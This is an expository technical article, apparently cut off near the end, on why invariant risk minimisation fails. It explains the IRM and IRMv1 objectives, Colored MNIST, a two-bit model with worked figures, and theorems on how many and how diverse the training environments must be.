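# When invariant risk minimisation fails: uninformative environments and the loss of useful correlations

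## What invariant risk minimisation tries to do, and two ways it can fail

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources and aims to keep only the relations between input and label that hold in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for models that do well on data like their training data but badly on data collected elsewhere. IRM can fail by leaving the model reliant on a misleading relation, or by removing relations that would have helped it predict the label.

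### Cows, camels and environments

The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green images as cows and beige images as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The training set may well contain a few cows on beaches, but these do not necessarily prevent the failure. As Lopez-Paz explains in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a network trained until it makes no errors can apply the colour rule to most images and memorise the exceptions one by one, so its perfect training score does not reveal the shortcut.

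The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports how a commercial image-tagging service labelled photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. The paper's main experiment used images from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place. A classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at the locations it was trained on and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region.

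In the vocabulary of this field each camera location is an *environment*: a labelled part of the data, collected under one set of conditions and treated as its own probability distribution. The shape of the animal is an *invariant feature*, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment, including ones nobody has photographed. The background is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut. It predicts the label in training, but that relation can weaken or reverse elsewhere. (Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word, because a feature that the label itself causes has a perfectly real connection to it. The looser sense is the usual one in work on IRM.)

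Researchers normally pool all the data and shuffle them. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the only information that could expose the shortcut. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength differs, while the relation between a cow's shape and the word "cow" is the same in both. If each photograph is labelled with its country, the training procedure can in principle detect this difference and stop relying on grass.

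### From causal prediction to IRM

The idea of learning from differences between datasets is older than IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on the fact that a variable's distribution, given all its direct causes, stays the same when something disturbs the rest of the system, as long as nothing disturbs the variable itself. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the input variables to see whether the label depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. It rejects the subsets that fail and returns the variables that appear in every remaining subset. With a valid test at the 5% level, the result contains no false causes with probability at least 95%. But the method can miss real causes. With only one environment, for example, even the empty subset passes the test, so the method identifies no causes.

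Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to apply the same principle to images, but this search doesn't work there because nobody can draw a sensible causal graph over pixels and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. The test also requires prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, which rules out data that are noisier in some environments than in others. IRM therefore learns a *representation*, a function Φ that turns the raw input into features, instead of choosing among given variables. It requires these features to relate to the label in the same way in every environment.

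### The aim and the objectives

Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. The aim is

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes environments that the training data do not cover. This is low loss in the worst environment, not low loss on average. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that existing methods already take care of the average. The reason for such pessimism is that a correlation which varies a little between training environments may vary a great deal later.

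A small regression from the 2019 paper illustrates this. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, with noise of variance σ², and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. Least squares on both inputs puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on $X_1$ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on $X_2$. If the training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the weights on $X_2$ are 0.91 and 0.95, and $X_1$ looks almost useless. But another environment may fix $X_2$ at a million, which would make the predictions far too large. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in every environment, and it is the only rule whose worst-case loss stays finite.

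Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D} \text{loss}\big(f(x),\, y\big).$$

Here $D$ is the pooled training set. The objective has only one term, which does not use the environment labels, so the model can use any correlation that lowers the pooled loss.

IRM adds a condition, which makes it a problem on two levels:

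$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi),$$

where, in each training environment $e$ and for any alternative classifier $v$, the pair must satisfy

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments and $w$ is a classifier applied to the features. Minimising the sum keeps training loss low, as in ERM. The condition requires that, with the features held fixed, the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. A "grass" feature fails because the right amount of confidence to place in grass differs between the country with 80% and the country with 90%. For the usual loss functions, the condition means that the average label, given the features, is the same in every environment.

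A representation that outputs nothing also meets the condition, which is why the first term matters. The goal is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which Rosenfeld and colleagues define as the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and no others.

Each condition in IRM is an optimisation problem of its own, too expensive to solve repeatedly while a network trains. The practical version, IRMv1, takes two shortcuts. It turns the condition into a penalty. It also exploits a redundancy: doubling the features and halving the classifier changes no prediction, so one can fix $w$ at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction directly. For a convex loss, 1 is the best multiplier exactly when the derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier is zero at 1. That gives

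$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The first term is again the training loss. The derivative in the second term measures whether scaling every prediction up or down slightly would lower the loss in that environment. It is squared so that the penalty is positive whichever direction would lower the loss, and λ sets the penalty's weight. At λ = 0 only the training loss remains, and the method is the same as ERM if the environments are of equal size. IRMv1 checks a weaker condition than IRM does, and one explanation of its failures is based on that difference.

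Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a close relative, V-REx:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\}\big).$$

V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across the $m$ training environments. A model that relies on grass has a lower loss where grass is a more reliable clue, so its losses differ and the penalty rises. V-REx can therefore favour a predictor with a higher loss in the easiest environment. This is a mistake when one environment is inherently noisier, because the losses should then differ. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly in that case and that IRM handles it.

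### The Colored MNIST experiment

The best-known test of IRM is synthetic and built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

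The numbers are chosen so that, in training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does. A model that recognised every digit would score 75% in both training and test because of the label noise. A rule based only on colour scores 85% on average in training and 10% at test. The table gives mean accuracies over ten runs of a small neural network, and the theoretical ceiling for any model that ignores colour.

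| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (in the form of IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied on colour. IRM's accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test, though still below that of a network trained on the images without colour.

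This 2019 result favours IRM in one respect. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings, including λ, by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the best minimum accuracy over the training *and test* environments. They did no such search for ERM. The 66.9% is better read as what IRM can reach with the right settings than as what a user without access to the test environment should expect. Krueger and colleagues reused those settings with the V-REx penalty in place of IRM's and got 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test.

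Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they applied the design to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, using three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut (inserting tokens that match the label, a hidden common cause, and biased sampling), and reversed the shortcut at test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data resembling the training set, it did worse than ERM in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Some loss on such data is unavoidable, because the shortcut helps for as long as it holds.

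### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues introduced a simplified version of Colored MNIST, which much of the theory uses to avoid the complications of neural networks. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability α, and the colour bit $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with its sign flipped independently with probability β. Across environments α stays fixed and β varies, so $X_1$ is the invariant feature and $X_2$ the spurious one. The original Colored MNIST experiment corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test.

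Under the square loss, ½(prediction − $Y$)², the best prediction is the average value of $Y$ given the model's inputs. ERM pools the two training environments, so colour is wrong 15% of the time. If both bits are +1, the case $Y$ = +1 has weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and the case $Y$ = −1 has weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the average of $Y$ is 0.6/0.675, or about 0.889. The other entries follow in the same way. The invariant predictor uses only the digit bit, which is right three times in four, so its prediction has the same sign as that bit and a magnitude of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

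| Digit bit $X_1$ | Colour bit $X_2$ | ERM prediction | Invariant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

Where the bits disagree, the sign of the ERM prediction follows colour. This helps in training, where the ERM predictor's loss is about 0.17 at β = 0.1 and 0.27 at β = 0.2, against 0.375 for the invariant predictor in both environments. At β = 0.9, the ERM predictor has the wrong sign 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, while the invariant predictor's loss is still 0.375. Even a predictor that always outputs 0 does better than ERM, with a loss of 0.5.

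In the same example, the derivative of the ERM predictor's loss with respect to the multiplier is about −0.042 at β = 0.1 and +0.042 at β = 0.2. Colour is more reliable than average in the first environment, so more confident predictions would lower the loss there. It is less reliable in the second, where less confident predictions would lower the loss. The derivatives cancel when the data are pooled, so rescaling the predictions would not reduce the pooled loss. The IRMv1 penalty adds the squares of the two derivatives, which gives 0.0036. For the invariant predictor, both derivatives are exactly zero.

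These quantities are small. The ERM predictor's training loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.314 lower than the invariant predictor's, so λ must exceed about 87 for IRMv1 to rank the invariant predictor higher.

### A spurious feature kept, a useful feature lost

If the training environments are closer together, at β = 0.14 and β = 0.16, the pooled data do not change, so neither does the ERM predictor or its advantage in training loss. Its two derivatives shrink to a fifth of their former size and the penalty to a twenty-fifth, so λ has to exceed roughly 2,000 for the penalty to outweigh that advantage. With β = 0.15 in both environments, the penalty is zero. The full IRM condition doesn't rule out colour either, because the best classifier that uses colour is the same in both environments, which makes colour look like an invariant feature in the training data.

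In the first kind of failure, the model keeps a spurious feature. This usually happens because the training environments lack *environment diversity*, meaning that the relation between the spurious features and the label differs too little, or in too few directions, across them. With many spurious features, even two quite different environments may be too few. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when the training environments are nearly identical, a model that uses spurious features can have a small gradient penalty in training and a large one at test.

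When the environments carry no informative variation, more data from them does not help. In the benchmark experiments of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), accuracy on the worst-served group of examples stayed low in this case even as the sample grew. The invariant predictor is not *identifiable* from such environments, which means that even unlimited data would not be enough to determine it.

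The opposite failure is the loss of a useful feature. In the extreme case, the predictor always outputs 0. In the two-bit model, this predictor satisfies the IRM condition exactly and has zero IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, so only the loss term penalises it. Milder forms require more than one invariant feature. For example, a cow has horns, a muzzle and a certain build, all of which correlate with the label in every environment. A classifier that uses only the horns can satisfy every invariance condition and do well on a training set full of horned cattle, but then fail to recognise hornless breeds.

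Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this *over-invariance*. They define it as the case where a subset of the invariant features predicts the label as well as the full set does in the training distribution, but not in the test distribution. They attribute it to both an overly restrictive penalty and a lack of diverse environments. In a synthetic test with eight invariant input dimensions with different noise levels, networks trained with IRMv1 and V-REx responded much more weakly to some of those dimensions than to others. The test compared features within each network, without comparing against an ordinarily trained network, so it is stronger evidence that the networks used invariant features unevenly than that the penalty caused them to do so.

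*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep-learning theory, lists both problems among the ways invariant training fails: environments that do not vary the right factors, and representations that collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative. Telling them apart matters in practice because the obvious remedies conflict. One may want a larger λ if a model still relies on colour, but a larger λ is likely to make things worse if the model has stopped using part of the digit.

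One model can have both faults. The 2019 IRM network's accuracy dropped 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale network, which suggests that colour still influenced its predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues observed that it was not perfectly invariant, and suspected that this was because there were too few examples at the extremes of its output. The network was also 2.7 points less accurate than the greyscale one in training, where any remaining use of colour should have helped it. It was therefore probably worse at recognising the digits too, whether because of the penalty or the other training settings. The 6.1-point gap between the two networks at test comes from some mixture of these faults, and the proportion can't be determined from test accuracy alone.

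## The view that the environments are at fault

IRM finds shortcuts by comparing environments, so it can reject a correlation only if that correlation differs between them. One explanation of its failures is that the training environments often lack such differences. In that case, neither a better penalty nor longer training would help, and the remedy would be to collect data under different conditions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* advises practitioners to estimate how diverse their environments are before they blame the algorithm.

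### Environments that do not vary the shortcut

In the two-bit model with a colour error rate of 15% in both training environments, the ERM predictor has the lowest possible loss and passes every invariance check. Both IRM and IRMv1 therefore return it for any λ.

No other method could do better with the same data, because the data could have come from either of two worlds. In one, colour has an error rate of 15% everywhere, and a model that ignores it ignores the best clue available. In the other, colour is wrong 90% of the time in some place that nobody sampled, and a model that relies on it does badly there. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so a learning procedure cannot distinguish them, and whatever model it returns is a poor choice in at least one. More examples would only make the estimate of that shared distribution more precise. Someone who knows that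 colour is irrelevant can convert the images to grey, but that knowledge does not come from the data.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves a version of this view for a linear model in which environments differ only in how strongly the label shifts each spurious feature. If each feature's shift is the same in every environment, every candidate set of features passes the invariance test, whatever the sample size.

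Splitting a dataset at random does not create useful environments because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, two random subsets of one dataset follow the same distribution. Splitting the data on some variable can produce real differences, but the wrong variable can destroy the invariance that IRM is supposed to find. In the two-bit model, splitting pooled data by whether the colour bit matches the label produces an ideal pair of environments. Colour is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while the digit is right 75% of the time in both. But if the data are split by whether the *digit* bit matches the label, the digit becomes the unstable feature, colour is right 85% of the time in both groups, and IRM keeps colour. Methods that infer environments from the data have to avoid the second kind of split.

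### Environments that vary it only slightly

Exact equality is a special case, but near-equality causes much the same trouble for IRMv1. Take environments with β = 0.15 − δ and β = 0.15 + δ, so that the pooled data, and therefore the ERM predictor, do not depend on δ. That predictor equals $0.29X_1 + 0.60X_2$. The derivative in the penalty is the average of prediction × (prediction − label), as Kamath and colleagues show for the square loss. For the ERM predictor this average is a linear function of β:

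$$g(\beta) \approx 0.849\,(\beta - 0.15).$$

The invariant predictor has a lower IRMv1 loss than the ERM predictor when λ is greater than the ERM predictor's advantage in training loss, 0.314, divided by the sum of the two squared derivatives. This threshold is 87 for error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, as given earlier, and it rises steeply as the environments become more similar.

| Colour error rates in training | Size of each derivative | Penalty before weighting | λ needed to favour the invariant predictor |
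|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.0424 | 0.0036 | 87 |
| 0.14 and 0.16 | 0.0085 | 0.00014 | 2,180 |
| 0.149 and 0.151 | 0.00085 | 0.0000014 | 218,000 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 | 0 | no value is enough |

In general the threshold is about 0.218/δ², because the derivative is proportional to δ and the penalty squares it. Rescaling the loss changes the constant (dropping the factor of ½ from the square loss would halve it), but the threshold still grows as 1/δ² as δ shrinks.

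These thresholds also make IRMv1 look better than it is, because they compare only two predictors. At λ = 87, the ERM and invariant predictors both have an objective of about 0.75, but the predictor $0.49X_1 + 0.36X_2$ has an objective of about 0.56. Its sign follows the digit, so it would still be right 75% of the time if the colour correlation reversed. However, its confidence depends heavily on colour, and at β = 0.9 its loss is 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 from always outputting 0.

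No finite λ makes the invariant predictor the exact minimum. Adding a small weight on colour lowers the training loss in proportion to that weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. For large λ, the best weight on colour is about 105/λ with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, and about 2,600/λ with 0.14 and 0.16. Reducing the weight to 0.1 takes a λ of roughly 1,000 in the first case and 26,000 in the second. With unlimited data one could choose an enormous λ here, so the environments do identify the invariant predictor in principle, but they provide very little evidence for it.

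### A shortcut made from several features

The two-bit model has a single spurious feature. When there are several, each can vary widely between environments while some combination of them stays constant. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed this case using a model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance σ_c² in every environment. The $d$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment $e$. The learner has unlimited data from each environment and observes a linear mixture of these features, from which they can be recovered.

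Their theorem sets a sharp threshold at $d$ environments. With more than $d$, and barring certain coincidences, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's condition and yields a non-trivial classifier ignores the spurious features. With $d$ or fewer environments whose spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the condition and has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Even a perfect solution to IRM's optimisation problem then relies on spurious features.

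An example with $d$ = 2 and unit variances shows why. Let the spurious means be (2, 0) in one environment and (1, 1) in the other. The first feature loses half its strength between them, and the second goes from useless to informative. But their projections on the direction (1, 1)/√2 are

$$\frac{2+0}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+1}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt 2.$$

The combined feature $s = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has mean $\sqrt{2}\,y$ and variance 1 in both environments, so in the training data it behaves exactly like an invariant feature.

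Such a combination exists in general because IRM imposes only one relevant equation per environment. If a Gaussian feature has mean ±$m$ and variance $v$, the best weight to put on it in a logistic classifier is 2$m/v$. A direction $p$ of unit length in the space of spurious features therefore passes if

$$\frac{p \cdot \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = c \quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same constant $c$ each time. These are linear equations in the $d$ components of $p$. When there are at most $d$ of them and the means are linearly independent, they have a solution with $c$ > 0. Adding the resulting feature to the invariant ones leaves one classifier optimal in every environment, and it lowers the loss because the classifier has more information.

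The proof that more than $d$ environments suffice is short when all the spurious variances equal some σ². Write the representation as $Az_c + Bz_e$, where $z_c$ and $z_e$ are the invariant and spurious features. If one classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment, then

$$(\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma^2 BB^\top)\,w = 2(A\mu_c + B\mu_e) \quad\text{for every } e.$$

The left side does not depend on the environment. Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves $B(\mu_e - \mu_{e'}) = 0$, so $B$ must send every difference between spurious means to zero. $E$ environments supply at most $E$ − 1 independent differences. If these span all $d$ dimensions, which requires $E$ > $d$, then $B$ = 0 and the representation contains no spurious feature. (The published proof covers unequal variances. It needs an extra condition on them, which happens to fail when they are all equal,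 but the subtraction argument deals with that case.)

In the example, the means of the two environments differ only by (1, −1), which leaves the direction (1, 1) free. A third environment exposes the combination if its mean lies off the line through the first two. A mean of (0, 0) works because neither spurious feature predicts the label there, so the best weight on $s$ is 0, compared with 2.83 in the other two environments. A mean of (0, 2) does not work because its projection on (1, 1)/√2 is still √2, even though the two features have swapped strengths compared with the first environment.

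Rosenfeld and colleagues note that exact coincidences of this kind have probability zero if the parameters come from a continuous distribution. Near coincidences can still be a problem in practice. For example, a third environment at (0, 1.9) satisfies the theorem, but the mean of $s$ there is 1.34 instead of 1.41, and this difference would hardly affect a practical penalty.

### How much damage the combination does

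Suppose the same example also has one invariant feature, with mean $y$ and unit variance, and that both labels are equally common. The accuracies below follow from the Gaussian model. In the last column, the test environment reverses the sign of both spurious means.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
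| Spurious combination $s$ only | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's condition in training. IRM chooses the one that uses both features, because it has the lowest loss.

The predictor that uses only $s$ shows that satisfying IRM's condition does not keep a solution close to the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with at most $d$ environments and linearly independent means, a predictor can satisfy the condition without using any invariant feature. Under a mild assumption about the balance of labels, this predictor makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where the spurious combination has the higher signal-to-noise ratio. In the example, that ratio is √2 for $s$ and 1 for the invariant feature. In their numerical examples, this kind of predictor kept its advantage until the number of environments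 was close to the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

They also tested the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. In five runs, IRM behaved like ERM with up to about six environments. It did well on data like the training data but failed badly when the spurious means changed sign. With more than six environments, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that an optimiser can easily miss.

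The simulation agrees well with the theorem, but its data came from the model the theorem assumes, and the researchers had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully to stop IRM from collapsing to the ERM solution. The simulation therefore supports the theorem's count of environments in the linear case. It can't show how many spurious dimensions a collection of photographs has, and without that number nobody can check whether a real dataset meets the requirement.

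### Why two environments are sometimes enough

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a sufficient number of environments for the linear case. Their result concerns regression, doesn't assume Gaussian data, and requires the environments to lie in *linear general position*. For a representation of rank $r$ built from $m$ observed inputs, this means that there are more than

$$m - r + \frac{m}{r}$$

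environments, and that they differ in enough independent ways. (Formally, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]x - \mathbb{E}[X\epsilon]$, one for each environment, must span more than $m - r$ dimensions, where ε is the noise in the label.) A representation that passes in all of these environments then passes in every environment. The idea is that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions.

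The formula can require a very large number of environments. With three invariant and six spurious features observed directly, $m$ is 9 and $r$ is 3, so it requires more than nine environments, while the later theorem requires more than six. If the same nine features appear as a linear mixture in 1,000 pixels, the formula requires more than 1,330 environments, while the later theorem still requires more than six. The 2019 result also does not establish what IRM returns when there are too few environments, so it does not show that a large number is necessary.

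Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues explain part of this. They prove that in the two-bit model, any two environments with different values of β determine the complete set of invariant predictors for all values of β. For the gradient condition behind IRMv1, this holds because a predictor's derivative is a linear function of β, and a linear function that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. The result also fits the linear count, since two environments outnumber the model's single spurious feature.

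They also have a more general result for inputs and labels that take finitely many values. Suppose that a parameter θ controls the environment and that every probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning a function that a power series describes around each point. Then almost any two environments are enough to identify everything that satisfies the full IRM condition across the whole family. For each grouping of inputs into features that is not invariant, the average label given the features changes with θ, and a non-constant analytic function takes the same value at two randomly chosen points with probability zero. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so two random environments rule out all the non-invariant groupings with probability one.

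This seems to contradict the linear theorem, where two environments can leave a spurious combination undetected as soon as there are two spurious dimensions. The results differ because a linear model has infinitely many candidate directions, and training selects one after the environments are fixed. Almost every direction named in advance will vary between two environments, but the optimiser can search for the one that does not.

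Photographs and neural networks are closer to the case of infinitely many candidates. The general result of Kamath and colleagues requires infinitely many training environments, forming a set with positive volume in the parameter space, both for infinite input spaces and for the gradient condition behind IRMv1.

Their counterexample shows that smoothness also matters. If the probabilities depend on θ continuously but not analytically, even all the environments with θ between 0 and ¼ may not be enough to identify which predictors are invariant between 0 and 1, because the family can change direction outside the range covered. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more negative result for non-linear representations, where counting degrees of freedom no longer works.

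### Learning more from each environment

The number of environments needed also depends on what the learner compares. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant of the Gaussian model in which the spurious features have a different, partly random covariance matrix in each environment. The number of environments its method needs grows only logarithmically with $d$. For a thousand spurious dimensions, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, although the theorem's bound omits constants and further logarithmic factors.

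The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. It uses the first group to find the largest set of directions in which the features have the same covariance, given the label, in every environment of the group, and discards the rest. It then repeats the search on the remaining directions with a new group. Because the spurious covariances vary at random, each round removes at least a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions with high probability, so the number of rounds grows with log $d$. Using new environments in each round prevents a direction that happened to match in one group from surviving every round.

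Chen and colleagues prove that, even with the extra randomness, a feature built only from spurious dimensions can satisfy IRM's condition when there are $d$ or fewer environments with linearly independent means. Each environment restricts the feature's weights to an ellipsoid through the origin. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ such ellipsoids generically intersect at an even number of points. The origin is one of these points, so there is at least one more, which gives a non-zero spurious feature that satisfies the condition.

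Feature matching does better because a covariance matrix contains many numbers, and the method requires all of them to match across environments, whereas IRM requires only that one classifier remain optimal. However, feature matching relies on a stronger assumption, that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. If cows in one country are mostly of a small breed and those in another are mostly large, body size violates this assumption even if its relation to the label "cow" is stable. The algorithm must also be given the number of invariant dimensions. Chen and colleagues mention another method that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but describe it as extremely brittle.

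The simulations used three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions and between three and 15 environments. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy, and both it and CORAL, an older matching method, needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. A second experiment used handwritten digits with an added row of noise. The algorithm's unsupervised stage would not have found features informative about the digit in these images, so the researchers tested variants of CORAL instead. Matching features at several layers of the network worked better than matching only at the last. This result indirectly supports repeated matching, but the experiment did not test the theorem's algorithm on images.

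The result weakens the claim that the environments alone are at fault. In this model, the same set of environments can contain enough information for one method and too little for IRM. Whether a dataset has too few environments therefore depends on the method and the assumptions.

### Measuring diversity

The number of environments does not measure how different they are, so *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* defines a separation γ. For each value of the invariant features, the paper compares the average of each spurious feature across environments and takes the largest difference between two environments in any one feature's average. γ is the root mean square of this difference over the values of the invariant features. In the paper's main linear model, where environment $e$ shifts the spurious features by $\mu_e$ times the label, γ is the largest difference between two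 environments in any single component of $\mu_e$.

To see whether every direction varies, the paper uses a matrix of environment differences:

$$F = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top.$$

For a unit direction $u$, $u^\top F u$ is the sum of the squared differences in that direction over all pairs of environments. The smallest eigenvalue of $F$ is this sum for the least exposed direction. If it is positive, the invariant features are identifiable apart from exceptional coincidences. With $E$ environments, $F$ has rank at most $E - 1$, so the smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if there are at least $d + 1$ environments, the same number as in the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. A positive smallest eigenvalue is sufficient but not necessary for identifiability, because fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

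The earlier example shows why γ alone can mislead.

| Spurious means in training | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of $F$ | Is the direction (1, 1) exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | No |
| (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | No |
| (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Adding the environment at (0, 2) doubles γ but provides no new information, while adding the one at (0, 0) instead gives the same γ and resolves the ambiguity. γ doesn't capture this difference because it is calculated for each feature separately, and a model can use any combination of features.

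The same problem affects the diagnostic the paper recommends for real data. This diagnostic measures each feature's correlation with the label in each environment, finds the range across environments, and reports the median over features. In the Gaussian example with the unhelpful third environment, both spurious features have a range of about 0.89, which looks like excellent diversity. The paper does warn that γ and this proxy depend on the choice of coordinates, and it recommends the eigenvalues of $F$ when the relevant features may be mixtures. It seems safer to assume that they may be mixtures when the features are inside a neural network.

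If the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ is at least a fixed fraction of γ², the paper also shows how much data one needs. With $k$ invariant and $d$ spurious dimensions, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* \propto \frac{k\,d}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half this number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice this number, the best estimator's expected squared error falls in proportion to $kd/(nE\gamma^2)$, where $n$ is the number of examples per environment. If γ falls to a fifth of its value, the required sample grows 25-fold. The required λ also grew 25-fold when the colour error rates moved from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.14 and 0.16, which cut the gap between them to a fifth. Although the models differ, in both the evidence against a shortcut is the square of a difference between environments.

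The theorem assumes that the problem is well behaved near the true solution, and its positive result applies to an ideal estimator that differs from IRMv1 and may be far too slow to run. In the paper's simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected invariant features from 20% to 100%. The paper's benchmark results are consistent with this.

### When diverse environments are still not enough

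The paper's other main result limits how much can be blamed on the environments. It constructs problems where the environments differ clearly and the data determine the answer, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it if a certain assumption holds. The construction starts from a problem with many inputs, in which the label depends on them only through one hidden direction that involves few of them. In each environment it adds a spurious input equal to the label times an environment-specific number, plus noise. Two environments are enough. An exhaustive search over directions recovers the invariant one from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Any polynomial-time algorithm that did so with comparable data would also solve the original hidden-direction problem.

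The theorem depends on the assumption that the original problem is hard. Similar problems have a well-known link to finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random network, which researchers believe to be hard, but the paper states that it does not derive its assumption from those results. The difficulty lies in finding a predictive direction among the ordinary inputs, whereas the spurious input is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The theorem therefore shows that diverse environments do not guarantee efficient learning, but it provides little evidence about whether separating invariant from spurious features is what makes the problem hard. The paper also lists conditions that make the task tractable, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label visibly change.

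### Counting domains for a different goal

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a much more optimistic count of the environments needed, but for a different task. It supposes that domains, its term for environments, are drawn at random from a fixed population. The learner sees a few and must produce a model whose error is below a threshold τ on all but a small fraction of new domains from the same population. The main assumption is that some available model has an error comfortably below τ on every domain.

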